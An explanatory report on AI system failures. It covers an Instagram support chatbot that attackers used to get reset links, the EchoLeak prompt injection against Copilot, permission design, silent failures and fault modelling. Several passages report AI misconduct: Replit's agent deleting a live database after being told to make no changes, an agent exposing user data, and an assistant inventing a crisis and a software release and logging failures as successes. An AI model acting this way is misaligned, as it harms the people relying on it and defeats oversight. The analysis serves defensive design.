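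Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5, explains what went wrong. Locked-out users could ask the recovery tool, which Meta called High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The system should have checked that the address matched the one on the account, but because of a bug it did not, and it sent links to unconnected addresses. Anyone who received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

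Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives April 17 as the start of the breach and May 31, 44 days later, as the date of discovery. It lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The average is about 460 people a day, although most of the takeovers may have happened near the end, when instructions spread on the messaging app Telegram. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, which would mean outsiders knew about it before the breach began.

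Some attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy, and others wanted an audience. Attackers posted pro-Iran messages from the account of a senior US Space Force official. Many reports also listed the Obama White House account among the victims. Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

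Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool and cancelled its outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attack. It then required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. The Next Web reports that more users lost access two days later, while Telegram members claimed that the method still worked. The lost access alone does not prove that the repair failed, since Meta's security check would also have shut people out. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human (*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*).

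### Why the press reported 34,000

A few days after the filings, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reported a higher figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents. Attackers breached only 20,000 of them, which matches the Maine filing, and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened to the other 14,000. The most likely explanation is that many were failed attempts. Engadget reports that attackers could request a reset for an account with two-factor authentication but could not take it over. Meta left such accounts out of the count it gave to the states. Other people may have received a link and never used it. If so, attackers targeted roughly 34,000 accounts, and 20,225 is the better estimate of how many they entered.

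Even the lower figure may be too high. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, describes it as a minimum, but Meta calls its count an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. An owner who had changed email addresses could have looked the same as a thief in Meta's records.

### Was the chatbot at fault?

Meta said that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Security reporters mostly wrote that hackers had tricked the chatbot. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) argued that Meta could block this tactic but not the many others like it, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job.

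The attackers seem to have needed little trickery. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection and blamed Meta for connecting a support chatbot to a process that could hand over an account so easily. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls it both a prompt injection and a confused deputy attack. Willison's view fits Meta's letter better. The tool was built to send reset links on request, so attackers did not have to override its instructions. It was still a confused deputy, because it could start a reset for any account and the system failed to check whether the requester had any right to do so.

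The two explanations describe parts of the same failure. The attack would not have worked if the reset code had rejected every unregistered address or if the chatbot had refused every improper request. Meta's defence is accurate about the bug but too narrow, because the company also let a stranger's message start a password reset and relied on the address check alone to make that safe.

Repairing the check is still a better remedy than training the chatbot to refuse suspicious requests. Even if the chatbot refused 99% of improper requests, an attacker who could keep retrying would probably get through eventually, and wording that worked once might work on thousands of other accounts. Code that compares two email addresses gives the same result however persuasive the request is. An engineer can test it by entering an unregistered address and confirming that the system sends no link, whereas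 nobody can test a chatbot against every possible conversation.

Meta has not explained how the bug arose. One possibility, by analogy with Tymshare's compiler, is that the reset code was safe in its original setting and became unsafe when engineers connected a new tool to it.

### Would human staff have stopped it?

A human support agent might not have verified the caller's identity, although The Next Web asserts that one would have. Attackers deceive human support staff too, as the security researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security. The Next Web also notes that username thieves used to bribe telephone company employees to transfer a victim's number. If an employee's reset screen had the same bug, it would not have warned them about a wrong address either. They could have compared the addresses themselves, but only if the screen showed the registered one and they remembered to look.

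But people would probably have limited the damage. At ten minutes a request, 20,225 resets would have taken about 3,400 hours, or roughly ten people working eight hours a day for all 44 days. Some might have noticed that many requests gave an unfamiliar address, or hesitated when a stranger asked for access to the account of SimpliSafe, a home-security company that was among the victims. In a large department, the suspicious requests might still have been hard to spot among thousands of genuine ones.

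An automated identity check might not have been enough either. Meta had begun accepting selfie videos as proof of identity in some account recoveries. The Decoder reports a security blog's claim that attackers fooled these checks with AI-generated videos of the account owners, though Meta's letter does not mention this.

### When the user is entitled to ask

Verifying the user's identity does not help if the user is genuine and the attack comes from a document. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. An outsider could email instructions meant for the assistant, a technique called prompt injection. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential documents and leak some of their contents to the outsider, without the employee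 clicking anything. Researchers demonstrated the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

An agent can also misuse its permissions without any attacker. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no further changes. It then deleted a live database containing records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input and did not remove the agent's permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin recovered the records.

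In a less well-documented case, an in-house agent at Meta exposed sensitive user data to unauthorised people, according to a March 2026 report cited in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026).

### Checking permission outside the model

These cases support a simple rule: a model may propose an action, but ordinary software should decide whether to allow it, using facts that the conversation cannot change. Write *A* for the set of actions the assistant can perform, *U* for those the user may take, and *D* for those open to the author of any outside text in the model's input. The software should allow only actions in

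*A* ∩ *U* ∩ *D*

which means actions that belong to all three sets. If there is no outside text, *D* drops out, and if there are several authors, each adds another set. David C recommends a version of this rule that came from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

Under the rule, the invented agency's software would identify the user from a login, never from what they type to the assistant.

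| Who is asking, and what the model has read | Changes to bank details that the software allows |
|---|---|
| Someone who has not logged in | None |
| A claimant who has logged in | Their own claim only |
| A caseworker, with no outside text | Any claim assigned to that caseworker |
| A caseworker, after the model has read a claimant's letter | That claimant's own claim, if assigned to the caseworker |

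Hardy proposed building the limit into the tool with a capability, an object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would have received one capability for its statistics file and another, from the user, for the debugging output. It would then have had no reason to use its own broad permission to look up a file by name. For Instagram, an equivalent would be a tool that sends reset links only to an account's registered address. An attacker could still fool the model, but the tool would have no field where the model could enter the attacker's address.

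The software could also have turned Lemkin's instruction into a permission by withdrawing the agent's right to change the live database until Lemkin restored that right. But such a rule works only if the code enforces it correctly. Meta's address check was already supposed to happen outside the chatbot, and it failed.

### The cost in usefulness

A strict address check turns away people who have lost access to their old email, including victims of hackers who changed the address on the account. If 200,000 people are locked out and 10% of them cannot open the registered email account, the check would turn away 20,000 genuine owners, about as many people as the Instagram attack affected. They could prove their identity in other ways, such as using a familiar device or speaking to an employee, but every alternative takes time or gives attackers something else to fake.

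The rule can block the tasks that make office assistants useful. An employee might ask one to compare a supplier's emailed quote with a confidential budget. Under the strict rule, the assistant loses access to the budget as soon as it reads the email. Designers could have a separate model, with no access to tools or files, read the email and pass on only the price as a number. The assistant would then never read the supplier's text, but this works only for tasks the designers anticipated, and the supplier could still lie about the price.

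Restrictions also make software harder to maintain. At Tymshare, each new restriction on opening files broke legitimate programs, and the conditions eventually needed 14 "ands" and "ors". Hardy reported that systems built around capabilities from the start were usually smaller and performed very well, though Hardy worked for a company that made such a system. Adding capabilities to an existing system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both designs.

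An organisation could instead ask the user to approve each exception, but people who approve nearly every request would provide little protection. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. The invented agency could still let its assistant explain why a payment was late, but send anyone who wanted to change a bank account to an ordinary login page. The change would take claimants a few more minutes, and those who had lost their login details would still need another way to prove who they were.

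## Why failures go unnoticed

During the 44 days of the Instagram breach, Meta's recovery tool kept taking requests and sending reset links, and a chart of links sent per day might have looked normal. This was a silent failure, in which the system keeps running and its automatic indicators show no problem. Human checkers catch some silent failures by reading cases. Without checkers, an organisation knows only what its indicators measure. Most indicators measure whether the software is running, which is much easier to establish than whether its answers are right.

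### What a green indicator shows

A web program returns a status code for each request it handles, and the code 200 means success. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs language models, calls a failure loud if ordinary monitoring detects it, such as a crash. A failure is silent if the program returns 200 and passes every health check but gets the task wrong. The invented agency's dashboard might show claims processed, average processing time, software errors and the number of flags. All four could stay normal while the agency wrongly stopped people's payments.

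*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a failure as invisible if every quantity the organisation measures stays within the range it has when the system works. Sometimes an additional measurement would reveal the failure. The agency could, for example, count flags separately for each city. In other cases, nothing in the existing data could reveal it. To find the frauds its model misses, the agency would have to investigate claims that look honest.

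Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. The percentage is less useful than the definition because the sample is small and includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not AI.

### Cases that change after training

A model learns patterns from old cases, and those patterns may not hold for new ones. Distribution shift is a change, after training, in the cases a model receives or in how their features relate to the outcome. Suppose fraudsters learn to buy old bank accounts, so the agency's model catches 60% of fraudsters instead of 90%. In the same year, many honest claimants open accounts with a new online bank, and the share of honest claims flagged rises from 2% to 2.3%.

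| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Frauds missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| False flags | 19,800 | 22,770 |
| Total flags | 28,800 | 28,770 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 21% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.9% | 97.3% |

The model now misses four times as many frauds, but the total number of flags has fallen by only 30 in a year.

The numbers in this example cancel conveniently, but something similar happened in American health care. The Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores of more than 5 million veterans a year. The share of high-risk patients who were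 hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

Accuracy, calculated from the published rates, was 89.87% in both years. Hospital admissions and deaths had become less common, but the algorithm still put a tenth of patients in the high-risk group because the threshold was based on rank. More of its flags were therefore wrong, but it also missed fewer patients, and the two changes cancelled out. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018. The drop came around the start of the pandemic.

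*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a detectable change in the data does not prove that a model has got worse, and that a model may have stopped working even if the data are valid. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that one research team found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but it warns against reading this figure as the share of medical tools that will decline.

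Testing before launch cannot rule out later failures either. *Validation is not enough* argues that even a properly conducted test estimates a model's performance only under conditions similar to those of the test, while hospitals keep changing their procedures, record-keeping and computer systems.

### A field that changes at its source

The agency's model also depends on data that other organisations supply. Suppose one city changes how it writes addresses, and the agency's software can no longer detect when two claims share an address. The address feature becomes 0 for every claim from that city. Zero is a valid value, so no format check fails. But a fraudulent claim with the feature values used earlier (0.9, 0.8 and 0.6) now scores 0.57 instead of 0.81, and the agency pays it. A claim from that city can reach the threshold of 0.7 only if both other features have their highest possible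 values.

If the city produces 3% of all flags, the agency loses about 17 of its usual 554 flags a week. Chance alone typically moves the weekly total by about 24. Someone watching the national total would see nothing unusual, even though the city's fraud detection had almost stopped.

To check Child Benefit claims, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. This was simple data matching rather than a learned model. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the 2024 pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the first full rollout, in August 2025, covered five years. HMRC had not planned the change and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The share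 of records that matched was about the same as in the pilot, so the match rate did not reveal the change.

HMRC had also weakened the human check that might have caught the resulting errors. In the pilot, experienced staff looked for evidence that a person was still working in Britain before HMRC contacted them, and this check removed 12% of the matches. For the rollout HMRC had only temporary staff, who could not do this reliably, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries, immediately suspending payments in each case. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland were among those who seemed never to have returned.

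The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the investigated matches were ineligible, down from 54% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the difference to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. Because so much changed at once, the figures cannot show how much harm the longer period did. HMRC learned of the wider problem from claimants' calls and press reports in October and changed its process within two to four weeks.

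Faults inside an organisation's own software can last longer. An engineer interviewed for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) recalled that a team took a few months to notice that one of its filters had excluded a quarter of the data.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes such problems. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. In one of the paper's examples, a company adopts new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model as well. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, without knowing that the model still relies on them for some products.

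### Labels that arrive late or not at all

Correct answers would reveal most of these faults, but getting them takes time. If a shift begins in January and the agency's investigations last six months, the first labels that reflect it arrive in July. By then, at the rates in the table above, the agency has missed about 1,500 extra frauds and flagged about 1,500 extra honest people. Averaging hides the problem even longer. After one month of new labels, a 12-month average of the share of flags that are right would fall only from 31.3% to 30.4%. With the veterans' algorithm, nobody can know whether a 90-day forecast was right until the 90 days are over.

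Many cases never get a label. The agency investigates only the claims its model flags, so it never learns about the frauds the model misses. If it treats all the other claims as honest, its measured detection rate is 100%, and it stays at 100% even when the number of missed frauds rises from 1,000 to 4,000.

False flags can also go unrecorded. Suppose only 20% of wrongly flagged claimants challenge the decision, all of them successfully, and the agency records every other flag as a case of fraud. It will discover only 3,960 of its 19,800 false flags and conclude that 86% of its flags are right, when the true figure is 31%.

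*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in hiring and parole. An employer learns how well its hiring model works only from the people it hires, so it gets no evidence when it wrongly rejects a good applicant. Similarly, a parole board learns about reoffending only from the prisoners it releases.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) explains that engineers often watch for changes in the inputs when true labels are missing. Statistical tests can detect these changes, but they cannot show whether the model's answers are still right.

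Retraining on these records passes the mistakes on to the next model, even if nobody has poisoned the data. If 20% of wrongly flagged claimants still challenged the decision, the records from the year after the shift would include 4,000 frauds labelled as honest, many of them using old bank accounts, and about 18,200 honest claims labelled as fraud.

### Finding fraud where you look for it

Feedback can also distort where an organisation looks. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 home visits a month in two districts, North and South, and a model divides the visits in proportion to the frauds found in each district the month before. In both districts, 10% of visits find fraud, but by chance South produced 60% of last month's cases. The agency therefore makes 600 visits in South and finds 60 frauds, and makes 400 in North and finds 40. These results seem to confirm the model's prediction that 60%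 of the frauds would be in South.

The next table shows how a small real difference grows. North and South start with equal visits, but the assumed fraud rate is 10% in North and 11% in South. The figures are averages and leave out random variation.

| Month | Visits to North | Visits to South | Frauds found in North | Frauds found in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
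| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

By month 25 the agency is finding 11 times as much fraud in South as in North, though the rate in South is only a tenth higher. The number of frauds found per 1,000 visits has risen from 105 to 109, so the figure a manager is most likely to watch has improved. At ten visits a month, North has a 35% chance of producing no frauds in a given month. After such a month, the model will stop sending anyone there, even if fraud in North later doubles.

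Ensign and colleagues proved a similar result for predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. They imagined an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in one area and a black ball for each in the other. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends an officer to the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every visit. If the rates are equal, the division of visits settles at a random level that depends on the starting records, so the police never learn that the rates are the same. The process can be extremely slow because the urn keeps all its old records. The agency's model settles faster because it uses only last month's results.

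In simulations using data from Oakland, California, a predictive system ended up sending all of the police to the busier of two areas, which should have received 56.7% of them based on estimated drug use. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The simulations do not show what Oakland's police actually did.

The remedy is to discount what officers find in places they visit often. In month 25, the agency makes about 91% of its visits in South, so it would discard 91% of the frauds it found there and 9% of those it found in North. That leaves about 9.2 frauds in South and 8.4 in North, which matches the true ratio of 11 to 10. This works only if officers find fraud at its true rate and still visit both districts.

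An agency that wanted only to catch as many fraudsters as possible might prefer to send everyone to South, which would be reasonable if the fraud rates never changed. But honest people in South would then face nearly all the visits because of a one-percentage-point difference, and the agency could not tell if the rates changed.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the two districts, the visits change which frauds the agency records, but not how many people commit fraud. A prediction can also change what people do, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an authoritative economic forecast would influence the economy and so invalidate itself.

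The usual mathematics of machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, whatever the model predicts. Performative prediction replaces this with *D*(*θ*), the distribution that results from using a model with settings *θ*. The performative risk of the model is its average error on the cases its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = average of loss(*z*, *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

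A model can do well on old data and badly once an organisation starts to use it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a search for models that work well on the distribution they create. It treats adversarial attacks as a special case, because the attacker changes an input in response to the model.

Some predictions cause the result that seems to confirm them. If an agency holds a flagged claimant's payment, the claimant may fall behind on rent, move out and miss the agency's letter. If the agency treats a missing reply as fraud, as Michigan's did, it would then record the flag as correct.

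Other predictions are self-defeating. Suppose the agency publishes a predicted fraud rate for a district and sends more inspectors where the prediction is higher, which deters fraud. If a prediction of *p* leads to an actual rate of 12% − *p*/2, a prediction of 12% produces a rate of 6% and looks wrong. Only a prediction of 8% comes true. Starting from 12%, retraining on each new result gives predictions of 6%, 9%, 7.5% and so on, approaching 8%. But if people react more strongly, so that the actual rate is 20% − 1.5*p*, each retraining moves the prediction further from 8%. In both cases, comparing predictions with results is a poor test of the model, because the prediction helped to cause the result.

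### Errors passed from one component to the next

Many pipelines contain several models, each using the output of the one before. Suppose the agency uses one model to read claimants' letters and another to compare the incomes stated there with tax records. A letter gives an income of £1,200 a month, but the first model reads it as £120. The second model accepts this figure because it is a positive number below £10,000, then finds that it doesn't match the tax record and flags the claimant. Engineers who examine the second model will find that it worked correctly, because £120 is a valid income. They could find the error only by checking the letter.

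The second model also doesn't receive the first model's confidence score unless engineers designed the pipeline to pass it on. Without that score, the second model uses £120 as if it were certain, even if the first assigned that reading only 55% confidence.

Small error rates add up along a chain of components. If five components are each right 98% of the time and make mistakes independently, all five are right only about 90% of the time, but dashboards that track each component separately would still show 98%.

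Improving one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose the letter-reading model overstates incomes by 10%, and the second model has learned to correct for this, so it turns a reading of £1,100 back into £1,000. When engineers fix the first model, it produces £1,000 and the second model lowers that to £909. Sculley and colleagues warned that models built to correct other models can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

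"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. A housing office might start reading an agency's saved fraud scores and delaying applicants who score above 0.5. If the agency then retrained its model and typical scores rose, more families would wait longer for a home, and neither organisation would know why.

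Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, gives the example of a filter that drops 95% of a table's rows without an error message. Khurana's system uses language models to write data-processing programs, and simple rules to detect sudden changes in the number of rows or blank values between stages. These rules would catch the filter but not the misread income.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

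When the later component is a language model, it can turn an error into convincing prose. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied this in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant performs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and sending a daily digest. Wu wrote detailed reports on 22 failures between April 9 and June 2, 2026. Each had continued for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic indicator looked healthy.

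In one case, a nightly job used a language model to summarise about 290 notes. A malformed character in one note cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. A logging function sent that message to the same place as the summaries, so the program saved it as a summary. A second step then used a language model to find themes in the saved material. The model found repeated error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). There was no crisis, but the assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine report. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". The most important repair was to send error messages to a different place from the summaries.

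Wu put four incidents in this class. In one, the model read a list of research papers related to the project and then announced a software release that had never happened. In another, a weekly review failed, and an ordinary program, not a language model, filled the gap with leftover headings and recorded the job as a success.

In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking backups to an external disk. It was also blocking some of the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the assistant recorded as normal. In the 13-hour failure, an AI agent wrote its notes in a file that happened to control the assistant's behaviour. From then on, the assistant answered every message with a code that the messaging software removed, so the user received nothing.

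A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, often because a report seemed shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. The tests caught almost none of these failures, partly because any failure they caught would not have counted as silent.

In a separate, more informative audit, Wu examined whether the checks in place before 15 of the incidents could have prevented them. None could have, though two might have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, the failure involved something that no check had been designed to consider. In 13 of the 15, checks added afterwards would block at least half of the failures of the same kind. Wu concludes that such checks are good at preventing old failures from recurring but poor at predicting new ones. Wu also found that 67 of the existing checks had run no code for months and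 had always passed. This came to light when Wu deliberately introduced a fault and a new check did not detect it.

This is a serious warning for an organisation thinking of replacing its human checkers with automatic tests, but it comes from one system with one operator. Wu and an AI model, Claude, classified the incidents without independent coders, and Claude also helped write the incident reports and the paper. Wu acknowledges that an unusually attentive user may have raised the 70% figure. That figure represents only about 15 of 22 incidents, so even if the 22 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 85%.

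### A larger record from Microsoft

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. Automatic monitors found the rest.

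This is much lower than Wu's 70%, but Wu counted only silent failures, whereas Microsoft's records include obvious ones such as slow responses and failed launches. Chen and colleagues found that 14.5% of a smaller set of severe incidents involved invalid output from a service that reported no error. These incidents are the closest to Wu's cases, and the team notes that users often report them. Two researchers classified the severe incidents independently and agreed on almost all of them, so these categories are more reliable than Wu's.

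More sensitive monitors could raise more false alarms, which already made up about 11% of the incidents that monitors raised for generative AI, compared with 3.8% for other services. Microsoft's monitoring may have improved since early 2024, because nearly half of the generative AI services in the study were still in development or preview. The data come only from Microsoft, which published percentages but not the exact number of incidents.

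Both studies can count only failures that someone eventually noticed. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are under-represented in incident records because most organisations cannot detect them. Wu makes the same point about the 60-day maximum, which could not include failures that were still silent when the study ended.

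## Modelling faults that lie dormant

A dormant fault is one that nobody has noticed, whether or not it is already doing harm. The longest of Wu's silent failures lasted 60 days and the shortest 13 hours. A fault that harms the same number of people every day would do about 110 times as much damage over the longer period. Engineers in nuclear power, car making and factory maintenance have studied dormant faults for decades, and some of their mathematics is simple enough to apply to a claims pipeline. An organisation can use it to estimate what it loses when it removes the people who used to notice faults.

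### Latent conditions and latent faults

The psychologist James Reason developed the idea of latent failures from disasters of the 1980s, including Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished them from active failures, which do immediate damage and usually come from front-line staff. The damage from latent failures "may lie dormant for a long time" until something local triggers it. The ferry crew's active failure was leaving harbour with the bow doors open. The latent failures were that there were too few crew and that managers had pressed them to keep to a tight schedule.

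Reason's numbers came from an industry analysis of 180 serious events at nuclear plants in 1983–84, which identified 387 root causes. Operators initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and designers. The analysis shows who created the causes, but not how long each had been present.

Reason compared latent failures to germs that live in the body without causing illness, and assumed that an accident becomes more likely as their number grows. Reason admitted that the comparison was "far from being a workable theory", and that it would be worthless if investigators could find latent failures only in hindsight. Ten years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) was more confident that organisations could find them before an accident. That article calls them latent conditions, because sensible decisions can create them too. For instance,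 recording a blank field as zero may have been harmless until the invented agency redesigned its form.

The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, uses a narrower term, "latent fault", for a fault that no safety mechanism detects and no driver perceives within a set time, according to Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*. A latent fault does no harm alone, but it can leave the car unprotected against a second fault. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) gives the example of a relay that cuts the power if an electric steering motor draws a dangerous amount of current. If the relay is stuck, it makes no difference to an ordinary journey, but it can't cut the power when the motor fails.

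Because the definition of a latent fault relies partly on the driver, removing the driver can make more faults latent. Mohan, Törngren and Behere studied this problem in the brakes of Scania trucks in *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2017). One existing monitor could detect a loss of braking from the driver pressing the pedal harder and harder, even when the brake system registered normal braking. A self-driving truck has no driver to press the pedal, so its software would have to estimate from the surroundings whether the truck was slowing down.

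Mohan and colleagues started with more than 700 automatic checks and narrowed them to 60 that needed a closer look. About 40 of those detected failures that the brake system could not handle alone, so the automated driver would have to. Their method also requires designers to identify and replace the tests for latent faults that drivers currently perform. The brake specialist was unavailable for the study, so the researchers worked with system architects and used the colour of the warning lamp to settle uncertain cases. An organisation that removes human checkers could similarly list everything its alarms leave for a person to notice.

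The agency can have both kinds of dormant fault. The misread blank field harms claimants from the first day, but if the software stops enforcing a limit on how many claims can name the same bank account, nobody loses anything until a fraud ring takes advantage. (Some analysts of machine-learning systems use "latent-hazard" for a problem that cannot cause an accident directly, such as mislabelled training data; see Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*.) For both kinds, the expected harm depends on how often faults arise and how long they stay hidden.

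### How many faults are active

A result from the study of queues, called Little's law, makes this precise. If ten customers an hour enter a shop and stay for half an hour on average, the shop contains five customers on average. For faults, write *λ* for the number that arise each year and *W* for the average time, in years, that each one lasts. The average number of active faults is

*λ* × *W*

James Reason thought that the number of dormant faults in a system at any one time determined the chance of an accident. An organisation can halve that number by halving either the rate at which new faults appear or the time they last.

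Suppose the agency's pipeline develops two faults a year. Each makes the model flag an extra 1% of the 990,000 honest claims, or about 27 a day, until someone discovers it and engineers immediately repair it. If detection takes 14 days on average, the faults cause about 760 extra false flags a year. If it takes 180 days, they cause about 9,760, on top of the 19,800 that the model produces when it is working normally. The fault rate and both delays are invented. With the 180-day delay, engineers would have to reduce the number of faults from two a year to about one every six years to bring the extra false flags back down to 760 a year.

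Human checkers will not notice every kind of fault. The agency's caseworkers would probably spot the blank field, but many of Michigan's investigators saw the same misleading averaged wages that the software used. In the next table, caseworkers find some faults after an average of 14 days, and complaints or an audit reveal the others after 180 days.

| Share of faults that caseworkers notice | Average delay | Average number of active faults | Extra false flags a year |
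|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 days | 0.08 | 760 |
| 60% | 80 days | 0.44 | 4,360 |
| 30% | 130 days | 0.71 | 7,060 |
| None | 180 days | 0.99 | 9,760 |

If caseworkers notice 60% of faults, removing the caseworkers adds about 5,400 false flags a year, not counting the individual mistakes they used to correct. But even with caseworkers in place, nearly 90% of the remaining extra false flags come from faults they cannot see. Halving the time caseworkers take to report problems, from 14 days to 7, would prevent only about 230 false flags a year, while halving the delay for the other faults would prevent about 1,950. Caseworkers who see only flagged claims would also be little help with a fault that makes the model miss fraud, such as the changed address format.

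### Safeguards that fail before anyone needs them

The broken limit on bank accounts needs a different calculation, because the agency loses money only if a fraud ring arrives while the limit isn't working. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand on industrial safety systems, derives the chance that a safeguard has already failed when someone needs it.

Suppose the safeguard fails at a constant rate *λ*, and staff test it at intervals of *τ* and repair any failure at once. At time *t* after a test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when *λt* is small. The chance therefore rises from zero just after one test to about *λτ* just before the next. Its average over the whole interval is about

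*λ* × *τ* / 2

Little's law gives the same answer. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval.

If the agency's limit fails once every five years on average, *λ* is 0.2 a year. With a yearly test, there is about a 10% chance that the limit isn't working when a fraud ring arrives. With a monthly test, the chance is about 0.8%.

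Dormant faults in safeguards matter less when parts rarely fail and tests are frequent. The car in the steering example tests its relay every time it starts, which the analysis assumes happens about once an hour. Combinations of a motor fault and a failed safeguard contributed only 0.02% of the calculated risk for one component, according to *In Compliance*, but few organisations test the rules around a predictive model every hour.

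A single cause can disable several safeguards, which limits the benefit of adding more. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system of three sensors that needs at least two to work. If each sensor fails once in a million hours, staff test them yearly and all failures are independent, the system is out of action about 0.008% of the time. If 10% of failures disable all three sensors at once, that rises to 0.05%, and the shared failures account for about 87% of it.

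Comparing two safeguards may not reveal a failure they share. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes a system with two temperature sensors that reports a fault when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the system reports no fault. Two fraud checks that read the same faulty address field have the same weakness.

### Defects that come before a breakdown

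Maintenance engineers often have a chance to find a defect before it causes a breakdown. The delay time runs from when an inspector could first notice the defect to when it causes the breakdown. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* traces the mathematics of this period to Christer, who introduced it for buildings in 1976. Unlike a long detection delay, a long delay time is good, because it gives engineers more warning.

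Sculley and colleagues' example of the old product numbers fits this model, with a delay time of a year. An engineer who reviewed the predictive model's inputs at any time that year could have removed the old numbers before they caused harm.

Write *F*(*t*) for the chance that a defect causes a breakdown within time *t* of appearing. If inspectors find every defect present at each inspection, and inspections are *T* apart, the expected number of breakdowns between two inspections is

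*λ* × ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*

A defect that appears a time *t* before the next inspection has a chance *F*(*t*) of causing a breakdown before that inspection, and the integral adds up these chances over the interval.

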